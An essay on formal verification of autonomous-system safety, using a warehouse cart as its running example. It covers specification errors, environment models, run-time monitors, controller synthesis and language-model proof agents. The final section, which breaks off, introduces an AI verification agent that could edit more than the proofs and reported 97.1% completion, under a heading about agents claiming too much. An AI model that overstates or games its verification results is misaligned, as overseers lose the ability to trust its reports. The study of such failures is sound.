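A robot that may act only when it can prove the action is permitted needs another way to choose when no option is permitted. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues deal with this by ranking violations. Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate the definitions in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. An ethical principle Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause ¬φ or let it happen. An ethical policy is a finite set of such principles, together with an order that determines which violations are worse. For example, a cart might have the principles E(nobody is hurt) and E(no stock is damaged), with the first violation ranked as worse. If its brakes fail and it must hit either a person or the shelves, it should steer into the shelves.

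In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built an agent of this kind for an unmanned aircraft and verified that it behaves unethically only when it has no plan that is more ethical. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) states the result as a choice of the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". An aircraft that wrongly believes a field is empty can therefore land on someone and still satisfy the property.

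Bringsjord and colleagues want a proof for every meaningful action, whereas Dennis and Fisher verify the decision-making program in advance using *model checking*, in which software tests a formula against every possible execution of a model. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) consider a "governor", a separate component that assesses a robot's options and keeps only the most ethical.

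Dennis and Fisher describe a later demonstration in which a person walks towards a dangerous object and the robot's planner suggests points where the robot could intercept the person. The governor ranks these suggestions by Asimov's three laws: protect humans, obey orders, protect yourself. The model checker gave the governor two or three options at a time. Under each law, either option in a pair could be better or the two could be equal, and the checker tried every combination. Whenever the governor chose an option that broke the third law, all the others broke the first or second. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that this shows the program applies the ranking correctly, but not that the ranking is right.

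### How specifications go wrong

A machine that does nothing may satisfy the specification, and adding a liveness property does not always prevent this. People could block the cart's aisle forever, so designers can only require something like

◇□clear → ◇bay,

A specification might require that if the aisle is clear from some moment on, the cart reaches the loading bay. If the model contains a pillar that always blocks the aisle, the condition is never true, and any cart satisfies the formula, even one that cannot move. Designers can find this kind of error by swapping in a controller that only brakes and checking whether the proof still succeeds.

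The specification may also miss a case. "If v > 0, then d > 0" is fine for a cart that only drives forwards. If someone later adds a reverse gear and records backward motion as negative v, the formula allows the cart to reverse over people. Writing v ≠ 0 instead of v > 0 avoids this. Code O also missed a case, but the prover returned "no", which revealed the gap. The gap in the cart's specification makes the proof easier, because the controller has less to guarantee, so a person has to notice that the specification omits reversing.

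Rules can also contradict each other, even when each looks sensible. Bringsjord and colleagues give an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm about a surgeon called Jones. Here s stands for "Jones performs a lifesaving operation" and t for "Jones tells the patient he is going to operate".

1. Ought(s)
2. Ought(s → t)
3. ¬s → Ought(¬t)
4. ¬s

Jones ought to operate, and it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient he will. If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient he will. And he doesn't operate. All four statements could easily be true together. But the first two imply that he ought to tell the patient he will operate, the last two imply that he ought not to, and standard deontic logic does not allow both.

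In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If P is true, then "P or Q" is true for any Q, and if P is also false, then Q must be true. A robot with Chisholm's four lines among its axioms could therefore produce a valid proof of "R1 may disconnect its patient", and the checker would accept it. Bringsjord and colleagues count such situations among the main threats to their method, since people will break rules even if robots don't. They were working on logics that can handle such cases.

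Designers can look for contradictions by having the prover try to derive something absurd, such as 0 = 1. The danger of a contradiction depends on whether the rules are axioms or the statement to be proved. In the hospital, the code is among the axioms, so a contradiction makes every statement provable and the check approves everything. The cart's specification is the statement to be proved. If it requires the cart to stop for people and never to stop in front of the fire exit, it can't be satisfied when a person is standing at the exit, so no proof will succeed and the cart won't run.

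The hardest errors to see are probably those in which a word means something different in the logic from what its author intended. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that can switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate. It follows the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other things, the doctrine forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. The designers gave "people are safe" a value of 10 and "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

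Then a fire breaks out at night, and people need the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on counts as a bad consequence, but it is also the means by which people reach safety, so the house is not allowed to carry out the evacuation, even though the total value would be +9. The designers had used a negative number to mean a small drawback, but in the formal doctrine it meant an evil on which no good may depend. The team that built the system could not agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that nobody's escape depends on a bad consequence.

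### Checking a specification

One way to check a specification is to try to prove statements that should follow from it. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the smart home always evacuates its occupants in a fire, by day or night. They distinguish such scenario properties, which test whether the rules are right, from properties that test whether the program applies the rules correctly.

Working out the unexpected consequences of a specification can also show where it needs an exception. Suppose the cart has stopped against a worker and pinned him to a shelf, so it ought to back away. In the model, the worker could move with the cart at up to 2 m/s, so contact could continue while the cart is moving. A controller that provably guarantees passive safety therefore has to stay where it is. The warehouse may want an exception for this case, and it's better to discover that while writing the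 specification.

Designers can also list runs that are clearly unacceptable and check whether the formula rejects them. For the cart, these might include reversing over someone, stopping in front of a forklift and sitting in the dock all day. The formula "if v > 0, then d > 0" accepts all three. Because this check doesn't need a controller or a prover, a team can do it on the first day.

Independent reviewers can miss what a specification implies, even when its rules look simple. Dennis and Fisher use the smart home as a counterexample to the argument that a system is correct by construction once stakeholders have read and signed off an explicit statement of values. The researchers who wrote the smart home's simple-looking rules still missed what they implied. Reviewers should therefore see both the rules and their consequences in particular situations. Alternatively, two people can formalise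 the same English sentence separately and use a prover to check whether their formulas are equivalent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could criticise proposed specifications and generate cases in which two proposed specifications give different results.

### Can harm be put into a formula?

Contact between a cart and a person is fairly easy to specify, but critics doubt that anyone can specify harm in general, or human values. Dalrymple and colleagues, who favour the method, illustrate the difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on a vast range of facts about the world and the person who receives it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, and people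 disagree about borderline cases.

Designers can substitute something measurable for harm, but the substitute may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it, a problem known as *Goodhart's law*. For example, few emergency stops may indicate careful driving among ordinary carts, but a planner that has to keep emergency stops low can just stop making them. Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't remove the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data fit several accounts of what people want, and that even unlimited data would not single one out.

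*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* collects and answers objections of this sort. One critic it quotes, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. The main reply is that a specification can be narrow. It can list states the system must not enter in one setting, without describing everything people value. It may even be enough to prove that a simpler backup controller can always recover the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They also point out that "the car does not hit anything" can be formalised for a whole vehicle even though nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like.

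Narrow specifications leave gaps, so Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using several at once. An action that one specification wrongly allows may violate another. This helps only if the specifications have different gaps, and each added specification makes proofs harder and contradictions more likely.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern tried to define harm itself in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). Under their definition, roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for them than an alternative action would have caused, and also worse than a *default*, the level of well-being taken as normal for the situation. If the cart makes a worker wait five seconds, he is slightly worse off than if it had given way, but whether it has harmed him depends on the default. The definition makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose the default and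 put values on the outcomes.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that specifying safety for chatbots seems intractable, because natural language is too open a domain, and recommends the method for systems such as power grids and supply chains. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues similarly called their own method "impotent" where people cannot formulate a code of conduct, and urged engineers not to put robots in life-or-death situations of that kind. So the objection seems right about "do no harm" as a single formula for a general-purpose assistant, but much weaker when applied to the cart. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that most other approaches to AI safety also have a gap between what people intend and what they specify, and that a written specification at least lets outsiders look for that gap.

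## Modelling the environment that the proof takes as given

A proof that the cart never hits anyone shows only that the cart meets its specification if the brakes, the floor and the people behave as the environment model allows. It doesn't show that they will behave that way. A mistake in the environment model can hurt people as easily as a mistake in the specification, and a proof checker will not detect either kind.

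The model has to be true of the warehouse and also strong enough for designers to prove that the cart may do something useful. Adding assumptions makes that proof easier, but it also makes the model more likely to be wrong.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

In the definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce it together: an environment model, a safety specification and a *verifier*, the procedure that establishes how far the system meets the specification in the model. The definition sets a condition for each:

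- The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.
- The model covers all future effects that matter to the specification and, if feasible, overapproximates them.

In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, describes the world model as separate from the AI system, though the term can suggest something inside it, such as a neural network's internal picture of its surroundings. The proof uses equations that the designers wrote down and that other people can read, so it doesn't depend on how the cart's route planner pictures the warehouse, or whether it does at all.

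The paper ranks approaches to each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Its scale for environment models has six levels.

| Level | Environment model | What it might be for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | A controller trained on recordings of past drives |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next camera image |
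| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made | A learned program for how people walk, compared with published ones |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The same program after experts have read all of it |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical law | A braking rate derived from the physics of tyre and floor |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | "The software never commands more than 2 m/s" |

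Dalrymple and colleagues expect models that engineers write by hand to reach level 4 or 5. That seems too high for the cart model, which is closer to level 3 because nobody has derived its 4 m/s² from physics.

The scale for specifications runs from 0, no specification, to 7, a complete formal account of everything people might want. The cart's hand-written formula is at level 3, which is for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Its lower half consists of tests, including *fuzzing*, in which a program keeps generating new inputs to try to make the system fail. At level 8, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider the minimum for a strong guarantee, testers know how much of the system's range of states they have not yet covered. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, which can be a proof that the probability is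 zero. Level 10 also requires that people can read the proof.

A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator shows only that the cart hits nobody in the simulator. One system can also mix levels, for example by combining a rigorous model of its sensors with a much weaker model of the people around it.

### Two models of one aisle

Suppose one worker is in the aisle. In the *standing model*, he stays where he is. If the brakes also deliver exactly 4 m/s², this model is *deterministic*, meaning that each action in each state leads to exactly one next state.

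The *walking model* lets the worker walk in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s and change course at any time. Designers who expect people to hurry might choose 2 m/s. This model is *nondeterministic*, meaning that it gives a set of possible next states without assigning them probabilities. If the cart is parked and the worker is 3 m away, then 0.1 s later he may be anywhere from 2.85 m to 3.15 m away.

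The two models lead to different theorems. With the standing model, the designers can prove that *if the worker never moves*, the moving cart never touches him. Once he takes a step, the theorem is still true, but it no longer guarantees that the cart won't hit him. With the walking model, they can prove that *if he never exceeds 1.5 m/s*, the moving cart never touches him, whatever path he takes. This theorem also covers a worker who stands still, since the model allows that too, but the cart has to keep a longer gap.

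A *probabilistic* model assigns a probability to each possible next state. From a week of video, the designers might estimate that a standing worker starts walking in one out of every thousand 0.1 s intervals. They could then prove that the chance of contact in an hour is below some number, which may allow the cart to drive faster. But this model probably assumes that workers set off regardless of what the cart is doing. If they step out because they hear the cart coming, the estimate is too low when the cart is approaching, which is when contact is most likely. The walking model doesn't assume anything about when or why people walk, so its theorem holds even if a worker deliberately tries to get hit.

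Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people nondeterministically because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection. Such a model would itself amount to a human-level AI.

Their formal definition allows both kinds of uncertainty at once. An environment model is a function

m: S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

where S is the set of states, A the actions and O the observations. Δ stands for probability distributions and 𝒫 for sets, so for each state and action the model returns a set of distributions over what the system observes and what state comes next. Suppose the brakes fail in any 0.1 s interval with a probability of at most one in a billion, and the worker moves as in the walking model. If contact is impossible while the brakes work, then the chance of contact in an hour, which has 36,000 intervals, is at most 36 in a million,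 whatever the worker does. The verifier reports this bound, and the system passes if the bound is within the range that people have decided to accept.

### Why overapproximation is safe, and when it isn't

Write R(s, a) for the set of states that can really follow state s after action a, and M(s, a) for the set that the model allows. The model is an overapproximation if M always contains R:

R(s, a) ⊆ M(s, a) for every s and a.

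Every real run then matches a run of the model step by step, so a proof that no model run contains a collision also applies to the real runs.

The argument works only for claims about every run. Passive friendly safety also includes the claim that a forklift driver *can* stop in time, and one suitable run is enough to prove it. Suppose real forklifts brake at 3 m/s², and a cautious designer lets the model's forklift brake at anything from 1 to 6 m/s². The model now contains a run in which the forklift stops in time by braking at 6 m/s², which no real forklift could do. For claims of this kind, the designer has to instead leave out any run that might be impossible.

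### The map and the territory

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack. The Moon had risen and radar signals were bouncing off it, which nobody who designed the system had predicted. The people who met to assess the threat decided that an attack was very unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith asked whether a proof that the system's program was correct would have prevented the false alarm.

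A proof of correctness shows that a program agrees with its specification, but people write both in terms of the same model. If a missile-warning system's model includes missiles but not the Moon, the program can meet its specification and still raise the alarm at moonrise. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this agreement *relative consistency* instead of "correctness". He argued that there is no theory of the relationship between the model and the world, and that simulations don't test it either, because people build the simulator from the same model. A model must leave things out to be usable, but actions take place in the real world, where those things still exist. For example, traffic lights with metal detectors under the road rely on a model in which traffic is made of metal, so they don't turn green for waiting cyclists.

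Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) applies this objection to recent proposals for provably safe AI. One of its examples is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor was defective. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

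Dickson argues that extending such proofs to the physical world would require precise models and complete data about the starting conditions, and that both are far out of reach. Predicting what a new virus does to someone would require simulating a human body over a period of years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. A project at Google that mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

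### Sound without being exact

Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a safety proof doesn't need this precision. A model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature. The model only has to be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true, even if it leaves out much that is true. Predicting a worker's next step exactly might well require a map of his brain, but the walking model needs only his position and a top speed.

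Ammann treats the virus the same way. She argues that to show a virus can't infect people, it is enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This doesn't require predicting how often a patient will cough. The check is cautious, since it would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The proof would therefore support the claim that the virus cannot enter human cells, which is useful but much narrower than the claim that the sequence is harmless.

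Another of her examples is less convincing. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber of the bat, and the robot later won some of its matches against people. As Ammann acknowledges, nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error. A player can misjudge some balls and still win the match, so the robot's wins show that the model was good enough for table tennis, but not that it was sound.

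Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally, and fairly, that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets people see them. They also argue that a dangerous AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans could exist only if accurate models of the world are possible. Even if that is true, people may not be able to read and audit those models.

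### What shows that a model covers reality

A safety proof may need its model only to be sound, but nobody can prove that a model is sound about the real world. Even if someone derived the cart's braking rate from the physics of tyres and floors, as level 4 requires, they would have to start from a description of this tyre and this floor, and that description could be wrong too.

So the evidence for the 1.5 m/s limit has to come from measurement, even though the proof covers every path a worker could take within it. Suppose the designers film 3,000 encounters between workers and carts, and no worker exceeds the limit. If the rate of faster workers were one in a thousand, the chance of filming none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The designers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, provided the encounters were independent and typical. In a warehouse with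 a thousand encounters a day, that could still mean almost one faster worker every day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would have to film about three million encounters without seeing a faster worker.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for accounting for such doubts. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the cart, with ten steps a second and ε at one in a million, this lower bound is 96% for an hour and 75% for an eight-hour shift. The true probabilities should be higher, since most errors in the model won't lead to a collision. But a strong claim about a long period still requires a very small ε.

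Designers can avoid the filming by choosing a limit that nobody could dispute. No one has run at 13 m/s, so a model with that limit certainly covers how fast people run. But generous limits help only with quantities that are already in the model. The designers at Thule could have allowed for any number of missiles at any speed, and their model would still have left out the Moon. The cart's model treats the cart and its load as one body. If the top box slides off when the cart brakes hard, it can hit a worker whom the cart never touches, whatever limit the model sets on walking speed.

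This problem is worse for models learned from data, because many learning methods produce wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. In theory, the remedy is to keep every model that fits the data and weight each by its probability, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that doing this exactly takes too much computation in most cases. Ammann wants AI systems to help experts write the models and, ideally, wants people to be able to audit every part. Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs but sees much less evidence that it will soon help with modelling, which he considers harder.

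Ammann's other safeguard is a *run-time monitor*, software that compares sensor readings with the model and switches to a more cautious controller if they disagree. This should work well for slow changes. Each stop measures the brakes, so the monitor can detect that they have weakened from 4.4 to 4.1 m/s² before they fall below the 4 m/s² assumed in the proof. Sudden changes are harder to handle. If a worker breaks into a run at 3 m/s, the monitor can make the cart brake at once, but the cart takes half a second to stop from 2 m/s. In that time the worker covers 1.5 m, twice as far as the walking model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues want the backup controller to have its own model with weaker assumptions. But a backup can only be provably safe with running workers if the cart has always kept the longer gap they require, and in that case assuming that people walk has little benefit.

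Zac Hatfield-Dodds's *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) is one of the critiques that Ammann's essay answers. In a comment on the essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. This seems wrong when the guarantee depends on a condition, because the monitor checks whether that condition holds. His other objection is more serious. He finds it laughable to claim that anyone can build overapproximations that are sound and still leave something useful to prove.

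### When the model allows too much

The broadest possible model of the aisle lets people appear anywhere at any moment. This model is sound, but a cart can provably satisfy passive safety in it only by never moving.

Designers can end up near this extreme by accident. Suppose that, to make the proof easier, they divide the floor into one-metre squares and record only which square the worker is in. In 0.1 s he can walk 0.15 m, so if he is near the edge of his square he may reach the next one. To be sound, the model must therefore let him change squares at every step, or ten times a second. The modelled worker can then move at 10 m/s, although the designers meant him to walk at 1.5 m/s. Every proof about the cart is still valid, but at 2 m/s the cart needs more than 5 m of clear aisle, so in a busy warehouse it will hardly move. Recording the worker's position to the centimetre would remove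 most of the error but require 10,000 times as many squares.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection is too sweeping, because Mitsch and colleagues have shown that a model for ground robots can allow for arbitrary movement by people and still let the robot reach its destination. The objection is much stronger where nobody knows the limits. Another commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone could overapproximate human psychology for an AI system that might manipulate its users. Someone suggested assuming that nobody comes to harm from fewer than N bits of information, and restricting the system to N bits. Setting N to zero would make the assumption safe but the system useless. Any larger N would need evidence, and the person who made the suggestion conceded that nobody knows a good value.

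The British research agency ARIA is funding work on this problem. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams of theorists developing a mathematical language in which to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of applications. The programme first aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced a shift towards the modelling and proof tools, citing the speed of AI progress. *Safeguarded AI* now names cybersecurity as the field in which to apply them. Much of the environment in cybersecurity is software, which is easier to model than a warehouse or a human body.

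The cart's designers can also change the warehouse to fit the model. They can fence off the aisle and fit the gate with a switch that cuts the cart's power and applies its brakes as soon as the gate opens. If the gate is far enough from the cart's path, the model no longer has to cover how people walk along the aisle. It must instead describe the fence, switch and brakes accurately, and an engineer can inspect all three.

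## Getting the system to produce the proof

Fencing off the aisle simplifies the cart's model, but someone still has to prove that the controller meets its specification in that model. A person can do this by hand for a machine as simple as the cart. Larger systems need software that helps find the proof, and until recently they also needed years of expert labour.

### The cart's guard

Suppose first that the person in the aisle is standing still. The cart is moving at 2 m/s, and its controller must check whether it can accelerate at 1 m/s² until the next decision, 0.1 s later. If it does, the cart will cover 0.205 m and reach 2.1 m/s in that time, then need another 2.1²/(2 × 4) = 0.551 m to stop. It may therefore accelerate only if the gap is more than about 0.756 m.

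A person walking towards the cart at 1.5 m/s keeps coming while the cart speeds up for 0.1 s and then brakes for 2.1/4 = 0.525 s. The person covers 0.938 m in those 0.625 s, so the cart needs a gap of about 1.694 m.

To cover other cases, let v be the cart's speed, d the gap, A the acceleration, b the braking rate, T the time between decisions and V the person's top speed. The guard is then

d > vT + AT²/2 + VT + (v + AT)²/(2b) + V(v + AT)/b.

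The first three terms are the most that the cart and the person can close in on each other before the next decision. The last two are the gap that the cart will need at that point, according to the invariant for passive safety:

if v ≠ 0, then d > v²/(2b) + V·v/b.

In each cycle the controller can leave a parked cart parked, brake, or accelerate if the guard holds. Parking and braking preserve the invariant, because a parked cart satisfies it whatever people do, and a braking cart's required gap shrinks as fast as the actual gap can. The remaining step is to prove that accelerating when the guard holds also preserves it.

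If the cart accelerates for t seconds, it travels vt + At²/2, the person walks at most Vt, and the speed rises to v + At. The invariant holds at that moment if the gap d at the time of the decision satisfied

d > vt + At²/2 + Vt + (v + At)²/(2b) + V(v + At)/b.

The right-hand side grows with t, so this condition is hardest to meet at the end of the cycle, when t = T and the condition is the same as the guard.

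The cart starts at rest, so the invariant holds at the start and therefore at every later moment of every drive. Whenever the cart is moving, the invariant implies that d is greater than some positive number, so the cart isn't touching anyone.

The algebra is routine once somebody has thought of the invariant. The specification, "if v ≠ 0, then d > 0", can't serve as the invariant, because a cart going at 2 m/s with a gap of 0.1 m satisfies it but then hits the person even with its brakes fully on. The hardest part of a proof about a program is often finding a condition that is strong enough to stay true after every step but weak enough to let the cart move.

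### Solvers and annotated programs

Software can take over the algebra. An *SMT solver* (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") looks for values that make a set of formulas true. To prove an obligation, a verifier uses the solver to look for a counterexample, meaning values that satisfy the assumptions but not the conclusion. A cart that brakes for t seconds from speed v covers vt − 2t² metres and slows to v − 4t. If the person is standing still, the solver would look for v, t and d such that

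d > v²/8 and d − (vt − 2t²) ≤ (v − 4t)²/8.

The first inequality means that the invariant held before braking, and the second that it fails afterwards. Multiplying out the second gives d ≤ v²/8, which contradicts the first. No values satisfy both inequalities, which proves the obligation.

A failed attempt can be just as useful. If a designer had set the guard at 0.7 m, the solver could have returned v = 2 and d = 0.72 as a counterexample. From that state, the cart accelerates and then has 0.515 m left but needs 0.551 m to stop, so it hits the person at about 0.5 m/s.

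Dafny, a programming language built for verification, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, both use solvers. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in Verus. The programmer writes each function's precondition after the word "requires" and its postcondition after "ensures", as in a Hoare triple. Verus derives the obligations from these annotations and passes them to a solver.

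The solver often needs more help than that. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) lists what users commonly have to add: intermediate assertions, loop invariants, and "decreases" clauses, which name the quantity that shrinks on every pass through a loop. Writing these requires knowledge of formal logic that most software developers don't have. So a solver can do the tedious part of the cart's proof, but the designers still have to find the invariant.

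### Proof assistants and their price

Some obligations are too complex for a solver to prove alone, such as the claim that a compiler preserves the meaning of every program it translates. People have usually proved these in a proof assistant, which they direct with commands called *tactics*, such as "use induction on the length of the list". The proof assistant displays the statements that still need a proof.

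A proof assistant such as Isabelle gives the user much more control than a solver does, but writing the proof takes a lot of work. The team behind the operating-system kernel seL4 wrote its proof in Isabelle. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the project involved 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, or about 23 lines of proof for every line of C. If an expert costs $200,000 a year, each line of C cost about $460 to verify. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that about nine of the 20 person-years went into general tools and libraries rather than seL4 itself.

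CompCert, the verified C compiler, took about six person-years in Rocq (then called Coq). Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny. Few products can justify this expense, especially since changing the program can mean repairing the proof.

### Deriving the controller from its specification

Designers can try to compute a controller from the specification instead of writing one and then proving it correct. Manna and Waldinger did this for programs that take an input, return an output and stop. The cart's controller keeps running while people move around the cart. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied programs like this in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989).

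They treated the problem as a game. In each turn the environment makes a move, such as a worker taking a step, and the controller responds. The controller wins if the whole run satisfies the specification. A specification is *realisable* if the controller has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. Many runs satisfy "Nobody ever touches the cart", but it isn't realisable, because a worker can walk into a parked cart.

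For safety properties, a simple algorithm finds the strategy. Suppose a box stands in the aisle, and the cart measures its gap to the box in whole squares. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per turn. Each turn, the controller raises the speed by one, lowers it by one or leaves it unchanged, and the cart then advances by the new speed. The safety property is that the gap never falls below 1.

The algorithm starts with every state in which the gap is at least 1 and deletes the states from which no choice leads to a state still on the list. At speed 3, even braking carries the cart two squares forward, so gaps of 1 and 2 go. At speed 2, braking carries it one square forward, so a gap of 1 goes. In the second round, speed 3 with a gap of 3 goes as well, because braking from there leads to speed 2 with a gap of 1, which is no longer on the list. The third round deletes nothing, so the algorithm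 stops:

| Speed | Gaps that remain |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 or more |
| 2 | 2 or more |
| 3 | 4 or more |

These states form an invariant that nobody had to think of. The guard then allows only moves that lead to a state in the table. If a person can walk about, a state stays in the table only if at least one move leads to a state in the table no matter which step the person takes.

Temporal formulas that include liveness are harder. To satisfy □(ordered → ◇delivered), a controller has to track whether a delivery is outstanding, and longer formulas may require it to track much more. Pnueli and Rosner's procedure can take time that grows as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is roughly the length of the formula. For n = 5 that is about four billion steps, and for n = 10 the number of steps has 309 digits. Provably, no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case.

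Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar found a cheaper class of specifications in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2006). In this class, called GR(1), the designers state rules for how each side may move, plus a requirement that if certain things keep happening, certain other things must keep happening too. For the cart this might be

□◇clear → □◇bay,

which means that if the aisle is clear again and again, the cart reaches the loading bay again and again. The time needed grows at most with the cube of the number of states. That is manageable for many circuits and simple robots, although the number of states still doubles with every yes-or-no variable, and 30 variables give more than a billion.

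Synthesis also makes mistakes in a specification more dangerous. A cart that parks across the aisle forever satisfies the formula above, because the aisle is then never clear. A person writing a controller would not think of doing this, but an algorithm may well return such a controller, since it meets the specification as written.

### Language models that write proofs

A language model can do the work that solvers leave to people, whether that is guessing an invariant, proposing an intermediate step, or writing the whole proof. If the checker rejects the result, it returns error messages and the model tries again. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) called this one of the best applications for such models, because it doesn't matter if they make things up.

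When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was new, it could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert as "project manager", according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. Later systems gave the model much of that job too. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) built one called EasyProver around an Anthropic model without training it further. One agent receives the obligation and can start others to try a different strategy or prove a helper lemma. Each of these works in a fresh session, can start further agents, and returns only what it found, such as a proof or a counterexample, so the first agent doesn't have to read the failed attempts. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents.

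Scores have risen quickly on Verina, a benchmark of 189 Lean programming tasks that Zhe Ye and colleagues published in 2025. The best model in their first results wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and sound and complete specifications for 51.0%, but with one attempt per task it produced proofs for only 3.6%. (Ganguly and colleagues give 4.9% as the best rate that Ye's team reported.) EasyProver now resolves all 189.

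"Resolves" includes cases in which the system proves that the statement is *false*. Ganguly and colleagues list an earlier system from the company Harmonic that resolved 183 of the tasks, proving 160 and refuting 23. In the refuted tasks, the program does not meet the specification that came with it, so no sound prover could have proved every task as stated.

In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave the name "vericoding" to generating code together with its proof from a formal specification. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications, and off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Those figures are a year old and probably far too low for current models. On NTP4VC, a set of 600 obligations from industrial verification, the specialised provers in an early 2026 study managed at most 3% within eight attempts, whereas EasyProver resolved 597. *Solving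 VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports proofs for every theorem in another benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. Its team also verifies code for customers, who need specifications written from scratch, and says it doesn't yet know how well the results will carry over to that work.

Models may have seen some of the answers to public benchmarks in training, which can inflate their scores but can't make a false proof pass the checker. To get fresh and harder tasks, Ganguly and colleagues had an agent solve programming puzzles in Rust, translated the programs into Lean and had another agent write specifications for them. A proof about such a program must handle details that mathematicians can ignore. For example, the sum of two 32-bit numbers may not fit into 32 bits, so the prover must show that this never happens. With 30 minutes per statement,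 EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. Its success rate was 84.1% for statements about edge cases and 31.0% for explicit contracts. Some of the statements it didn't prove may be false, since an AI system wrote them.

Models can also write very long proofs when the mathematics is already known. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) announced that Claude had produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved the CompCert compiler from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The original took six person-years, but the agents had a finished proof to work from.

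### When an agent claims too much

Kleppmann's argument assumes that the model can change only the proof, but an agent that works on a whole software library can edit other things too. Sun and colleagues tested such an agent on curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses and that people had already verified in Verus. They replaced the library's proofs with 1,178 gaps for the agent to fill. An early version of their system ran for 52 hours, at a cost of $1,452, and reported that it had completed 97.1% of the verification.

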